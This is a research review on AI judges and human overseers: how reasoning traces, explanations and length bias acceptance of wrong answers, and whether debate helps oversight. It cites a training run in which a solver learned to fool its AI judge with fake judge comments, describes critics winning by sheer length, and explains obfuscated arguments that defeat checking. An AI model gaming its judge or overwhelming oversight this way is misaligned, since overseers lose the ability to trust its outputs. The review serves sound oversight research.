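Models now do much of the checking that human raters and graders used to do. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, call AI judging the dominant way of evaluating language models. If an AI judge accepts a wrong answer because of the reasoning attached to it, the mistake may reach whoever relies on the grade before any person has looked at it. AI judges also make large experiments practical. Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 judgments, while Palod and colleagues' study of exam answers had 1,000.

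### Ten judges, with and without the trace

In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had ten AI judges assess answers shown either alone or with the answering model's reasoning trace. The model had not been asked to make its reasoning persuasive. The questions came from two factual datasets, Natural Questions (single facts) and HotpotQA (several facts combined), and two mathematical ones, GSM8K (grade-school problems) and MATH500 (competition problems).

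Tu and colleagues define the paper's "overconfidence" column as the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted, but the figures only add up if it is a share of all answers. On Natural Questions, 76.8% of the answers were wrong, so dividing the column's figures by 0.768 gives the false acceptance rate. The table shows six of the ten judges. The small model Qwen3-8B wrote all the answers, including the ones it judged.

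| Natural Questions | Right accepted, answer only | Right accepted, with trace | Wrong accepted, answer only | Wrong accepted, with trace | d', answer only | d', with trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 90% | 97% | 77% | 92% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84% | 96% | 50% | 86% | 1.02 | 0.65 |
| GLM4-Z1-32B | 75% | 85% | 19% | 57% | 1.54 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o | 89% | 83% | 30% | 29% | 1.73 | 1.51 |
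| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 91% | 75% | 45% | 23% | 1.49 | 1.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91% | 56% | 29% | 8% | 1.88 | 1.59 |

The weaker judges behaved as the worry predicts. With the trace, they accepted a few more right answers and many more wrong ones.

Tu and colleagues conclude that the three strong judges (the last three rows) can sometimes use the trace as evidence, but these figures mainly show that the judges became stricter. With the trace, Claude caught most of the wrong answers it had missed before, but it also rejected nearly half of the right ones. Its accuracy still rose from 75.8% to 84.0%, because most answers were wrong and a stricter judge therefore scores higher. A judge that rejected everything would have scored 76.8%. Discrimination was lower with the trace for all ten judges, though for the three strong ones the drop could be due to chance. On HotpotQA, GPT-4o and DeepSeek also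 became stricter without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The verdict format may explain some of this. Judges had to say "certain" if they were sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" if not, without reasoning first, so a judge that merely had doubts counted as rejecting the answer. Claude's threshold also seems to have shifted between runs. When it saw only the answers, it accepted 91% of Qwen3-8B's right answers to Natural Questions but only 29% of the larger Qwen3-32B's, although an answer of a few words gives little sign of which model wrote it. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that judges of similar accuracy differed widely in leniency, and that longer, more detailed prompts almost always made them stricter.

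### Why easy maths makes the trace look helpful

The reasoning trace seems to make Qwen3-8B an excellent judge on GSM8K but a poor one on a set of 140 MATH500 answers, half of which are right.

| Qwen3-8B as judge | GSM8K, answer only | GSM8K, with trace | Balanced MATH500, answer only | Balanced MATH500, with trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 76% | 99.8% | 89% | 100% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 40% | 87% | 53% | 84% |
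| Correct verdicts | 75.2% | 94.6% | 67.9% | 57.9% |

On both sets, the judge accepted nearly every answer once it saw the trace. That gives a high score on GSM8K, where accepting every answer unread would have scored 94.0%. Of the 30 wrong answers, the judge accepted 12 without the trace and 26 with it. The trace had some use, since four of the five answers that the judge still rejected were wrong. But a judge that misses this many errors isn't a safeguard, even if its overall score is high.

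The balanced set also shows that a judge's strength only roughly predicts how it will react to the trace. Llama3-8B, one of the weakest judges, improved with the trace. It accepted 97% of right answers, up from 80% without the trace, and slightly fewer wrong ones. DeepSeek, one of the strong judges, accepted 83% of wrong answers without the trace and 87% with it. Each of these rates is based on only 70 answers.

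### Traces from a stronger model

The strong judges were no longer cautious when the traces came from DeepSeek-V3.1, which answered 46.4% of the Natural Questions correctly. All six judges that Tu and colleagues tested accepted far more of its wrong answers when they saw its reasoning. The share accepted rose from 17% to 87% for GPT-4o and from 12% to 63% for Claude. The other four judges, including DeepSeek itself, accepted 18–34% without the reasoning and 91–98% with it.

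A lower threshold for accepting answers can't account for all of this. GPT-4o's d' fell from 2.50 to 0.68 and Claude's from 2.59 to 0.42, so the traces removed most of their ability to tell DeepSeek's right answers from its wrong ones. The judges had rejected most of the wrong answers when they saw them without the reasoning, so the reasoning must have persuaded them.

*Variation in Verification* (2025) suggests why. Weak models often contradict themselves, which gives a judge an easy reason to reject the answer. When a strong model makes an early mistake, such as missing a case, its later steps tend to be consistent with that mistake. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *Justified or Just Convincing?* that, across seven models and five question sets, the most accurate models tended to give the justifications that helped AI judges least, mainly because their wrong answers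 were harder to catch.

DeepSeek's traces may still have been unusually convincing for reasons other than the model's strength. Qwen3-32B also answered more questions correctly than Qwen3-8B, but its traces raised GPT-4o's acceptance of wrong answers only from 32% to 38% and left Claude's at about 2%.

### Disturbing the reasoning

To find out what the judges were responding to, Tu and colleagues edited Qwen3-8B's traces on Natural Questions. They inserted four true but irrelevant sentences, such as one about the Earth orbiting the Sun every 365 days, to disrupt the flow without adding errors. They then made some or all of these sentences false, for instance by changing 365 days to 100.

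| Share of all answers accepted | Original trace | Four true sentences at the start | One of the four false | "All false" version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91% | 61% | 59% | 48% |
| Llama3-8B | 97% | 93% | 95% | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 18% | 13% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 24% | 1% | 1% | 0% |

The interruption caused most of the drop in acceptance, and false statements had a smaller and less consistent effect. The same true sentences had less effect at the end of the trace, where GPT-4o still accepted 39% of answers and Qwen3-8B 86%. Acceptance fell even though the additions made every trace longer, so these judges weren't simply rewarding length.

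The paper reports only the overall share of answers accepted, so we can't tell whether the judges were rejecting right answers or wrong ones. But DeepSeek accepted only 1% of the answers, and 44.8% were right, so it must have rejected nearly all the right ones. A sudden list of facts about oceans and bones may also have looked like a malfunction. The experiment is better evidence that judges react to an obvious break in the reasoning than that they reward fluent writing.

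### Ordinary explanations for a fixed answer

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 AI judges that can read images. The judges had to decide whether an answer about a chart, a medical scan or another picture was correct. There were 84 right answers and 96 wrong ones. Each appeared with no explanation, with a plain justification written afterwards, or with the reasoning the model produced along with the answer.

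| Average of 14 judges | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 76.7% | 57.6% |
| After-the-fact justification | 87.4% | 70.3% |
| Reasoning produced with the answer | 88.3% | 71.4% |

This is close to a pure change in acceptance bias. The threshold (c) fell by 0.39 with the justification and 0.45 with the reasoning, while d' showed no clear change. Overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

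Two controls show that the content of the explanation mattered. Text that looked like an explanation but contained nothing specific made the judges very slightly stricter, and reasoning taken from a different question made them much stricter. Here too, the results contradict the idea, made famous by the photocopier experiment, that any reason is enough to persuade.

The eight open models accepted about 20 percentage points more of the wrong answers when they saw an explanation. Of the six proprietary models, four accepted 4 to 13 points more, and two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, accepted fewer. Even Gemini 3 Flash, which was the best at answering the questions itself (73.9% right), accepted more wrong answers when they came with a plain justification, with its rate rising from 59% to 67%.

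### Do AI judges prefer longer answers?

Older AI judges had a reputation for rewarding length, as human raters do, but the newest ones seem to penalize padding. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) took pairs of correct answers and padded the clearer one with redundant sentences. GPT-3.5 Turbo then chose it 9 percentage points more often. Five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, chose it 10 to 19 points less often, even though they were instructed to ignore length. Reward models have changed in a similar way, and some now prefer shorter answers even when those answers are wrong.

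AI judges still tend to prefer longer answers when the extra text isn't just padding. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) compared twelve AI judges with human annotators on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. The judges preferred the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons and the humans in 60.2%. On overall quality, the gap between judges and humans was practically zero when the two answers were of similar length, but 9.1 points when one was at least twice as long. In medical grading, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that an answer twice as long as another to the same question ranked about 1.3 places higher. In both studies, the longer answers may have been better, because length and content varied together.

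The results may differ because some judges can tell filler from substance. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o marked down filler but rewarded completeness, while Gemini and Llama judges favored longer answers either way. Preferring substance can still lead a judge to choose the wrong answer. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) found that judges often preferred the more informative of two answers about an image even when it was wrong. On pairs where the more informative answer was wrong half the time, the judges did only slightly better than guessing.

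Norman and colleagues found almost no link between length and verdict, with correlations below 0.011 for all 21 judges. That is surprisingly low, because human raters usually lean towards longer answers and the judges agreed with human choices about 80% to 85% of the time, excluding ties. The researchers showed each pair in both orders. If they recorded the verdict by position but didn't swap the lengths to match, a real preference for longer or shorter answers would have cancelled out, but the paper doesn't give enough detail to tell. The researchers also used only one set of instructions.

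### What carries over to people

Zhu and colleagues showed 19 undergraduates and three AI judges the same 40 answers to competition maths problems, with or without the model's justification. Half of the answers were correct.

| Correct verdicts | Answer only | With justification |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 83.6% | 80.9% |
| AI judges, immediate verdict | 55.0% | 84.8% |
| AI judges, reasoning first | 85.0% | 90.8% |

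The students did slightly worse with the justification, though the difference was well within chance. The AI judges improved from 55.0% to 84.8%, partly because the researchers deliberately picked answers that AI judges had often misjudged without a justification. Still, AI judges that reasoned first were much closer to the students, who had passed a maths test and could work on the problems. Tu and colleagues' judges gave immediate verdicts, so they are a limited guide to how a person with time to think would judge.

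A plausible one-sided explanation makes AI judges more likely to accept an answer, whether or not the answer is right. This is the finding most likely to carry over to human overseers, and Marusich and colleagues saw the same pattern in people.

The evidence that a judge's strength matters is only suggestive. On Natural Questions, Claude behaved somewhat like the doctors in the skin study, who resisted wrong explanations better than lay people did but gained nothing from right ones. However, a model's size and test scores aren't the same as a person's expertise, and Tu and colleagues' strong judges didn't all behave alike. The finding about stronger generators is a warning, and researchers should test whether it holds for people by showing them wrong answers to the same questions from weaker and stronger models.

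Results on length carry over least between people and AI judges. Longer text can get higher ratings from both. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) found that word count correlated with ratings of recommendation explanations at 0.46 for people and 0.51 for AI. But superfluous wording raised people's ratings in Weisberg and colleagues' experiment, while the newest AI judges rate it lower. An AI judge also processes all of a 10,000-token trace, whereas a person may skim it or notice only its length.

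## Are debate judges misled by elaborate arguments?

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to oversee AI systems that know more than they do. An opponent tries to point out the weaknesses in a persuasive argument, which the overseer would otherwise have to find alone. If this works as intended, elaborate arguments should mislead debate judges less than they mislead overseers who hear only one side.

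### How debate and consultancy work

Two advocates in a debate, often copies of the same model, argue for opposing answers over a fixed number of rounds. In many studies both write at the same time, so neither has the last word. The judge then reads the transcript and picks an answer. When developers use debate for training, they reward the advocate the judge sides with.

Consultancy has only one advocate, the consultant. Researchers usually assign the consultant an answer to defend, which is wrong half the time, and often let the judge ask questions. In *open consultancy*, the consultant chooses which answer to defend.

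A consultant can add any detail that sounds convincing, but a debater who adds a detail also gives the opponent something to attack. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) gives an example about supersonic passenger flights. One debater defended the true statement that the United States banned them in the 1970s, and mentioned that Concorde entered service in 1976. The other had to argue that the country had only researched such flights and given up, and added that "you cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist". A judge who has heard of Concorde can reject this clever-sounding line at once.

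An opponent in a debate only helps if the judge can tell when an attack has succeeded. Debate also relies on lies being easier to refute than to defend. If an opponent can make a true detail look as doubtful as a false one, adding details won't help the honest side.

### Debates about a story the judge can't read

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people judged answers to questions about long stories. The advocates could read the story, but the judges saw only what the advocates quoted. When the advocates were human, judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. Debate with AI advocates didn't produce a similar benefit.

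*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) repeated the comparison with newer models as advocates, and this time debate helped.

| Correct answers | No advocate | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues also made the advocates more persuasive by having a model write several versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most persuasive. As consultants, who argue unopposed, became more persuasive, the AI judge became less accurate, because the selection helped consultants arguing for wrong answers more than those arguing for right ones. When two debaters argued against each other and both became more persuasive, the judge became more accurate.

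Khan and colleagues also allowed consultants 300 words per round and debaters 150, to keep the judge's total reading equal in both formats. Over three rounds, a judge could read 900 words for one answer in a consultancy, but 450 for each answer in a debate. Some of the consultants' influence may have come from this extra length.

Debate may also have helped mainly by revealing parts of a hidden text. In 2024, a Google DeepMind team led by Zachary Kenton tested AI judges on a wider range of tasks, including some where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. On those tasks, according to Carro and colleagues, debate was little better than having the judge answer directly. It could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

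### Judges who already have an opinion

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 judges who already had views about COVID-19, half mainstream and half skeptical. The judges assessed claims such as whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical masks. GPT-4o played the advocates and could cite reference sources. Judges gave a verdict before and after each session, with 448 sessions of debate and 448 of consultancy. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy.

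The change in consultancy was small, but how often judges agreed with the consultant changed a lot. Rahman and colleagues report enough detail to calculate this second change.

| Judges who shared the consultant's position | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Consultant right (218 sessions) | 61.9% | 83.9% |
| Consultant wrong (230 sessions) | 39.1% | 62.6% |
| d' | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| c | −0.01 | −0.66 |

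Judges became more willing to agree with consultants, by about the same amount whether the consultants were right or wrong, and hardly any better at telling them apart, so the change was almost purely in acceptance bias. Without that bias, judges with a d' of 0.67 would have been right about 63% of the time. The bias accounts for only about 3 of the 10 percentage points by which consultancy trailed debate. Most of the rest is because judges were better at telling right answers from wrong ones after debates.

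Consultancy lowered the accuracy of judges with mainstream views from 63.4% to about 56%, but raised that of skeptical judges from 59.3% to 64.3%. When a mainstream judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, the judge kept the right answer in only 39.5% of sessions. Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. Among skeptical judges, though, final accuracy was only 4.7 points higher with debate than with consultancy, a difference that could be due to chance.

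Carro and colleagues chose topics on which people have weaker opinions, such as nuclear fusion and mirror-image molecules. Claude Opus 4.5 argued for and against statements about these topics, with each debater taking three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers wrote each false statement to match the true one in length and detail, so judges couldn't simply choose the more detailed claim. They analyzed decisions from 507 people across five experiments, including 92 people in the main debate experiment and 80 in consultancy.

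| Human judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Accuracy after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Wrong judges who switched to the right answer | 19 of 54 | 16 of 39 |
| Right judges who switched to the wrong answer | 4 of 38 | 18 of 41 |
| Average confidence before | 58% | 57% |
| Average confidence after | 68% | 73% |

After a consultancy, judges who were initially right changed their minds about as often as those who were initially wrong, and judges became much more confident. After a debate, judges who were initially wrong were more than three times as likely to change their minds as those who were initially right.

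The groups are small, and the debate group began with more wrong answers to correct. The two groups' final accuracy differed by about 9 points, with a margin of error of about 15. The study is better evidence that debate improved people's judgments than that people were more accurate after debate than after consultancy. Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a question about a related subtopic. They were right 58.4% of the time, which is not clearly better than guessing.

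Combining judges' verdicts seemed to help more. When Carro and colleagues formed groups of three people who had read the same debate and gave confident judges more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing the debate with other people didn't improve verdicts further.

### Debate has mixed effects on AI judges

Carro and colleagues showed the same kind of debates to AI judges, most of which already knew many of the answers.

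| AI judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma were statistically significant. Reading both sides lowered the accuracy of Gemma, a small model, to the level of guessing. Adding an opponent was therefore not enough to protect a weak judge from a persuasive false argument. Consultancy lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 84.4% to 76.6%, and the model did no better with debate.

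Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. That would explain why people, whose accuracy started near chance, gained more than most of the models. It can't explain Gemma's loss of accuracy, which seems to be a failure to weigh the arguments.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when AI judges benefit from debate if their verdicts would decide which answers a model learns to repeat. A strong model, the proposer, solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for its solution. A second copy of that model, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the baseline, called open consultancy, the same proposer argued without a critic.

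In three of the five model pairs, the critic reduced the judge's false acceptance rate by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct solutions the judge rejected stayed about the same. The judge therefore became better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, not just stricter. In the other two pairs, debate made no clear difference.

Elasky and colleagues found that in the successful pairs, unlike the unsuccessful ones, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions, and the judge checked what the critic said. In one unsuccessful pair, the judge, gpt-oss-20B, had done its own checking in 67–82% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed from consultancies. With a critic present, that share fell to 16–31%, and the judge tended to summarize the disagreement instead of working out who was right. With only five pairs, these conditions are only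 a hypothesis about when debate works.

### When the AI is usually right

Assigning consultants a wrong answer half the time makes it easy to measure how often they mislead people, but real AI systems are usually right more than half the time. An overseer who knows this may start out believing the AI and then give too much weight to evidence for its answer, a tendency called *confirmation bias*.

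Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested oversight under these conditions. They told participants that the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and chose questions on which it was right 75% of the time. The questions covered law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions and could question the AI freely. Half first read AI-written arguments for both answers, similar to the two-sided explanations in the exam study.

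People who read both arguments moved less towards the AI's answer, and they were more accurate than the others when the AI was wrong. But they weren't clearly more accurate overall, getting 73% of answers right compared with 69%. Always accepting the AI's answer would have scored 75%. The researchers also hadn't planned the analysis that showed the benefit on wrong answers. In 2024, Kenton's team found a similar pattern with AI judges, who were more accurate after hearing an opponent when the model was wrong, but less accurate when it was right.

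In the second study, 106 people had much more time. Each answered 48 questions, reading GPT-4's answer and argument and then researching each question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. Accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it, so the list didn't help. After the research, both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when those answers were wrong.

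These results show that time and outside sources aren't enough to make people better overseers than if they simply trusted the model. Confirmation bias may not have been the only reason. People may also have found online sources that seemed to support a wrong answer, or lacked the expertise to interpret what they found.

### Has anyone varied the length of the arguments?

Most of these experiments compare arguments that have an opponent with arguments that don't, rather than long arguments with short ones. Several use word limits to prevent differences in length. In Michael and colleagues' study, the instructions to AI debaters limited the length of an argument and the total length of its quotations. Carro and colleagues limited each debater's turn to 100 words. Such designs can show whether an opponent helps, but not whether longer arguments mislead judges more easily.

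Khan and colleagues varied argument length, but with an AI judge. Some debating strategies won more often but also produced longer arguments, and they couldn't tell whether the strategy or the length was responsible. So they ran a tournament on 291 questions in which two models wrote arguments of about 100, 200 or 300 words. The longer arguments won more often. In all their main experiments, they therefore rejected any debater's argument outside 70 to 150 words.

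This tournament shows that length can help a debater win when the opponent writes less. It doesn't show that the judge becomes less accurate when both debaters write more, since the advantages could cancel out. Khan and colleagues tested this more directly by extending debates to as many as six rounds. The strongest AI judge stayed about as accurate, while GPT-3.5 became clearly less accurate after the second round. Extra rounds made consultancies more accurate, perhaps because the judge could ask more questions. Elasky and colleagues similarly found that removing the rebuttals made almost no difference in the pairs where debate worked. Full debates and debates with only opening statements led to the same verdict 94–99% of the time.

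Khan and colleagues found a clearer example of elaboration doing harm. Their software marked whether each quotation really appeared in the story, and they told judges to trust only the verified ones. The AI judge was most accurate when debaters could use only quotations, less accurate when they could add arguments, and least accurate when they could use only arguments. The debaters' own words therefore helped the wrong side more than the right one, even though an opponent could reply. Human judges always saw quotations and arguments together, so the study doesn't show whether people would also do better with quotations alone.

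*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family on hard maths problems, with a weaker model as the judge. The model played both the solver, which wrote a solution, and the critic, which earned more reward the more often the judge rejected the solution. In early experiments without word limits, the critic's replies grew much longer and it soon won on almost every problem.

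About two-thirds of the solutions were correct when training began, so the judge must have been rejecting many correct solutions. The critic's elaborate arguments against solutions lowered the share of correct ones the judge accepted, whereas the usual worry is that elaboration leads judges to accept too many wrong ones.

Training stayed stable when the critic was limited to 50, 100 or 150 words, and the three limits gave similar results. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% when trained without a critic and 77.3% when trained on the correct answers. Without a critic, accuracy later fell as the solver learned to fool the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included comments made to look as if they came from the judge.

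In work by Kenton and colleagues, length limits stopped a critic from overwhelming an AI judge, which is evidence that unlimited length can let a critic do so. But they don't report detailed results for the unlimited version, and the critic may have learned other tricks besides writing more. A critic limited to 150 words may also be unable to explain a subtle error clearly.

None of these results shows how argument length affects human debate judges, because the experiments with people compared formats or added arguments for the other answer without separately varying length.

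### Mistakes that neither side can find

Even a judge who ignores length could be misled by an argument that is too complicated to check. In 2020, Beth Barnes described this as the *obfuscated arguments problem*. A dishonest debater makes an argument with so many steps that the opponent can't find the mistake with reasonable effort, even though they know there must be one.

For example, suppose a debater claims that a number with thousands of digits is prime. The debater divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into a million ranges and claims, separately for each range, that it contains no factor. If the number is really the product of two huge primes, exactly one of these claims is false. The opponent can run a quick test to show that the number isn't prime, but finding the false claim would mean finding a factor, which is far beyond any ordinary computer. If the rules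 require the opponent to challenge one claim, it will almost certainly choose a true one and lose.

Questioning the dishonest debater won't help, because it can't locate the mistake either. In this example the opponent could show the judge the quick test, but many false conclusions have no such test. The judge also can't just accept the objection that there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest opponent could say the same about any long argument, and sound arguments would then lose too.

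Short word limits probably keep arguments like this out of the experiments. Elasky and colleagues did not face this problem, because their critic could often point to a specific input on which a program failed. The problem matters most for questions that need long arguments, where a strict word limit would also prevent the honest side from making its full case.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a solution in 2025, called *prover-estimator debate*:

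1. The prover breaks its main claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives the probability that each smaller claim is true, without having to say which one is false.
3. The prover chooses one of these estimates and argues that it is too high or too low.
4. The debate continues on that claim in the same way, until it reaches one simple enough for the judge to decide.

In the prime number example, the estimator could give each claim a one-in-a-million chance of being false. Together, these small doubts are enough to make the main claim unconvincing. To win, the prover would have to show that one of the estimates is clearly wrong, which it can't do reliably because it doesn't know where the mistake is. Hiding a mistake from both sides therefore no longer helps, and the honest side needs only about as much computing power as its opponent.

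The guarantee assumes *stability*, meaning that tiny errors in the estimates don't change the conclusion. The argument about the prime number is not stable, since a doubt of one in a million about each step undermines it. This instability is useful when the argument is false, but a true argument of the same form would be just as fragile. An honest prover would need a sturdier argument, perhaps one with several independent lines of evidence, and some true claims may not have one. The proposal also assumes that the judge decides the simplest claims correctly and that training teaches both models to play well. The last assumption can fail, as it did when Kenton and colleagues' critic learned to win by writing more.

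## Which study designs can detect the effect?

To detect unearned acceptance, an experiment has to show that longer reasoning causes overseers to accept more wrong answers. It also has to show whether overseers become better or worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Most existing designs can't do all of this, but their shortcomings suggest a better one.

### What common designs miss

A trust questionnaire can't separate earned trust from unearned trust, because a reader who rates an answer highly may have followed a sound argument or just been impressed by its length. In *Critical or Compliant?*, 27.5% of the people who read a trace with a missing step didn't notice the gap and still gave at least 5 out of 7 for agreement or trust. Confidence ratings have the same problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed Python tasks with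 a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect without any visible sign of failure. Participants often missed these defects while feeling highly confident.

A study that measures only overall accuracy can miss a change in bias. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people whether sets of 16 words contained a certain theme. Some had no help, while others saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Neither accuracy nor d', which measures how well people tell sets with the theme from sets without it, differed significantly between the groups. But people who saw recommendations had a lower threshold (c) for saying that a theme was present, by 0.19, or by 0.34 when the recommendation came with an explanation. Measuring only accuracy would also miss a greater readiness to agree with the AI, which is a different bias from readiness to say that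 a theme is present.

A judge can become more accurate overall while catching fewer errors. When Cai and colleagues added explanations to answers about images, the AI judge Gemma 3-27B's overall accuracy rose by 1.7 to 6.7 percentage points, but the share of wrong answers it rejected fell by 8 to 10 points.

A study that compares answers with reasoning to answers without it can't isolate the effect of length, because even a short explanation can raise belief in a claim. According to *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018), this effect grows when people have seen earlier facts explained in the same way. Participants who read a series of similar explanations may therefore become easier to persuade as the experiment goes on.

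A study that compares naturally long answers with naturally short ones can't separate the effect of length from the effect of difficulty. People who reject more of the long answers may simply be noticing that more of them are wrong. In *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, Wang and Reid (2026) found a correlation of −0.25 between length and accuracy for one small model, Qwen3-4B. The correlation almost disappeared when they compared only short and long traces that followed the same plan for the same question.

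### The same answers at several lengths

A better design shows people the same answers at several lengths, makes half of the answers wrong, and assigns the versions at random. It could work like this:

1. Choose questions that participants can't solve but whose solutions they can partly follow.
2. Have a model answer each question many times, and keep one right answer and one wrong answer, each with its reasoning.
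3. Prepare the reasoning for each answer at, say, 60, 300 and 1,500 words, without adding or removing evidence.
4. Give each participant a random selection in which half of the answers are wrong and no question appears twice. Across participants, show each answer equally often at each length.
5. Ask participants whether each answer is right and how confident they are.

A factorial design pairs every reasoning length with both right and wrong answers, so researchers can calculate a hit rate (the share of right answers accepted) and a false acceptance rate (the share of wrong answers accepted) for each length. Suppose longer reasoning raised the hit rate from 70% to 77% and the false acceptance rate from 50% to 58%. Overseers' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d') would hardly change, going from 0.52 to 0.54, but their threshold for accepting an answer (c) would fall from −0.26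 to −0.47. The effect would be almost entirely a greater willingness to accept answers, whether right or wrong. If the false acceptance rate instead fell to 42%, d' would rise to 0.94, and the longer reasoning would have helped overseers judge correctness.

A study should take its right and wrong answers from the same questions. Otherwise most of the wrong answers would come from harder questions, and people might react to the difficulty of the question rather than to the answer.

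Steyvers and colleagues came closest to this design. They showed participants explanations of three lengths for the same questions and included many wrong answers. But the long explanations had a median length of at most 115 words, and the shorter versions changed the model's arguments or left them out. Participants also received a flat fee, so they earned nothing extra for judging carefully.

*Show me the evidence* (2026) describes a fact-checking experiment that crossed the type of explanation with the AI's correctness and its stated certainty. Participants could use the AI's verdict or "do more research", and those who chose research said whether they thought the AI was wrong or just needed more information. This design suits studying overseers who can pass a doubtful case to someone else. But it used only eight claims, so the results may depend heavily on which ones the researchers picked.

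Researchers also have to decide whether to show each person reasoning of several lengths or only one. Length may be more persuasive when people can compare, so the safest choice is to include a group for each arrangement.

### Adding words without adding evidence

Changing only the length of the text is the hardest part of these studies, because longer text usually contains more reasons or facts, as it did in Chen and colleagues' hiring experiment and Wu and colleagues' study of beliefs. Restating the argument, adding irrelevant detail and cutting a trace short come closer, but each method has a flaw.

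Suppose an explanation reads, "The train travels at 60 km an hour for 3 hours, so it covers 180 km." A longer version might restate this as three lots of 60 km making 180 km. The restatement adds no new reason, but it may make the argument easier to follow and check. Repetition may also make a claim feel familiar, and so more believable.

Adding irrelevant but true facts, such as that a kilometre is 1,000 metres, lengthens a trace without changing its argument. But readers may take these facts as a sign of knowledge or of a malfunction. When Tu and colleagues inserted stray facts into traces, most of their AI judges accepted far fewer answers. An unnatural addition could therefore hide an effect of length.

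Cutting a reasoning trace at fixed points keeps the model's own wording but may remove useful checks. In a wrong trace, the cut may also come before the mistake, so people who read the short version don't see the evidence against the answer. They might then accept more wrong answers than people who read the full trace, even if length itself has no effect.

Wang and Reid's work suggests how to check that a short and a long version contain the same reasoning, although they studied how length affects models, not readers. For arithmetic problems, they used a program that extracts each calculation and what it depends on, then estimates whether two versions are equivalent. They also had an AI judge read both versions and decide whether they were equivalent. Longer versions improved the models' accuracy, but the improvement was three to four times as large for pairs chosen by the program as for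 pairs chosen by the AI judge. It also depended on which model had written the longer version. Experiments on readers should therefore use several writers and check equivalence in more than one way, including a check by someone who knows the subject.

Studies can also compare pairs of natural traces that follow the same plan. These traces look more realistic than rewritten text. But Wang and Reid found that the longer trace's extra text was more likely to contain checks when only that trace had the right answer, and those checks may also be good evidence for a reader.

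Researchers should use at least two of these methods because their flaws differ. For example, restated reasoning might persuade people because it is clearer, but clarity couldn't explain the same result from irrelevant detail.

### Which mistakes, and how often

Researchers can plant mistakes in sound reasoning or collect mistakes that a model made on its own. Planting lets them choose the type and position of each mistake. In *Critical or Compliant?*, two annotators found the intended error in 95.8% of traces and an unintended one in only 3.3%. But the mixture of planted mistakes may be unrealistic. Missing steps, which people rarely notice, affected roughly 56% to 68% of unaltered traces from six models. A study that planted only contradictions would make people seem better at checking than they are. The main result should therefore come from natural mistakes, and planted ones can help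 explain it.

The order of the answers also matters. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, people caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but they are a good reason to randomize the order.

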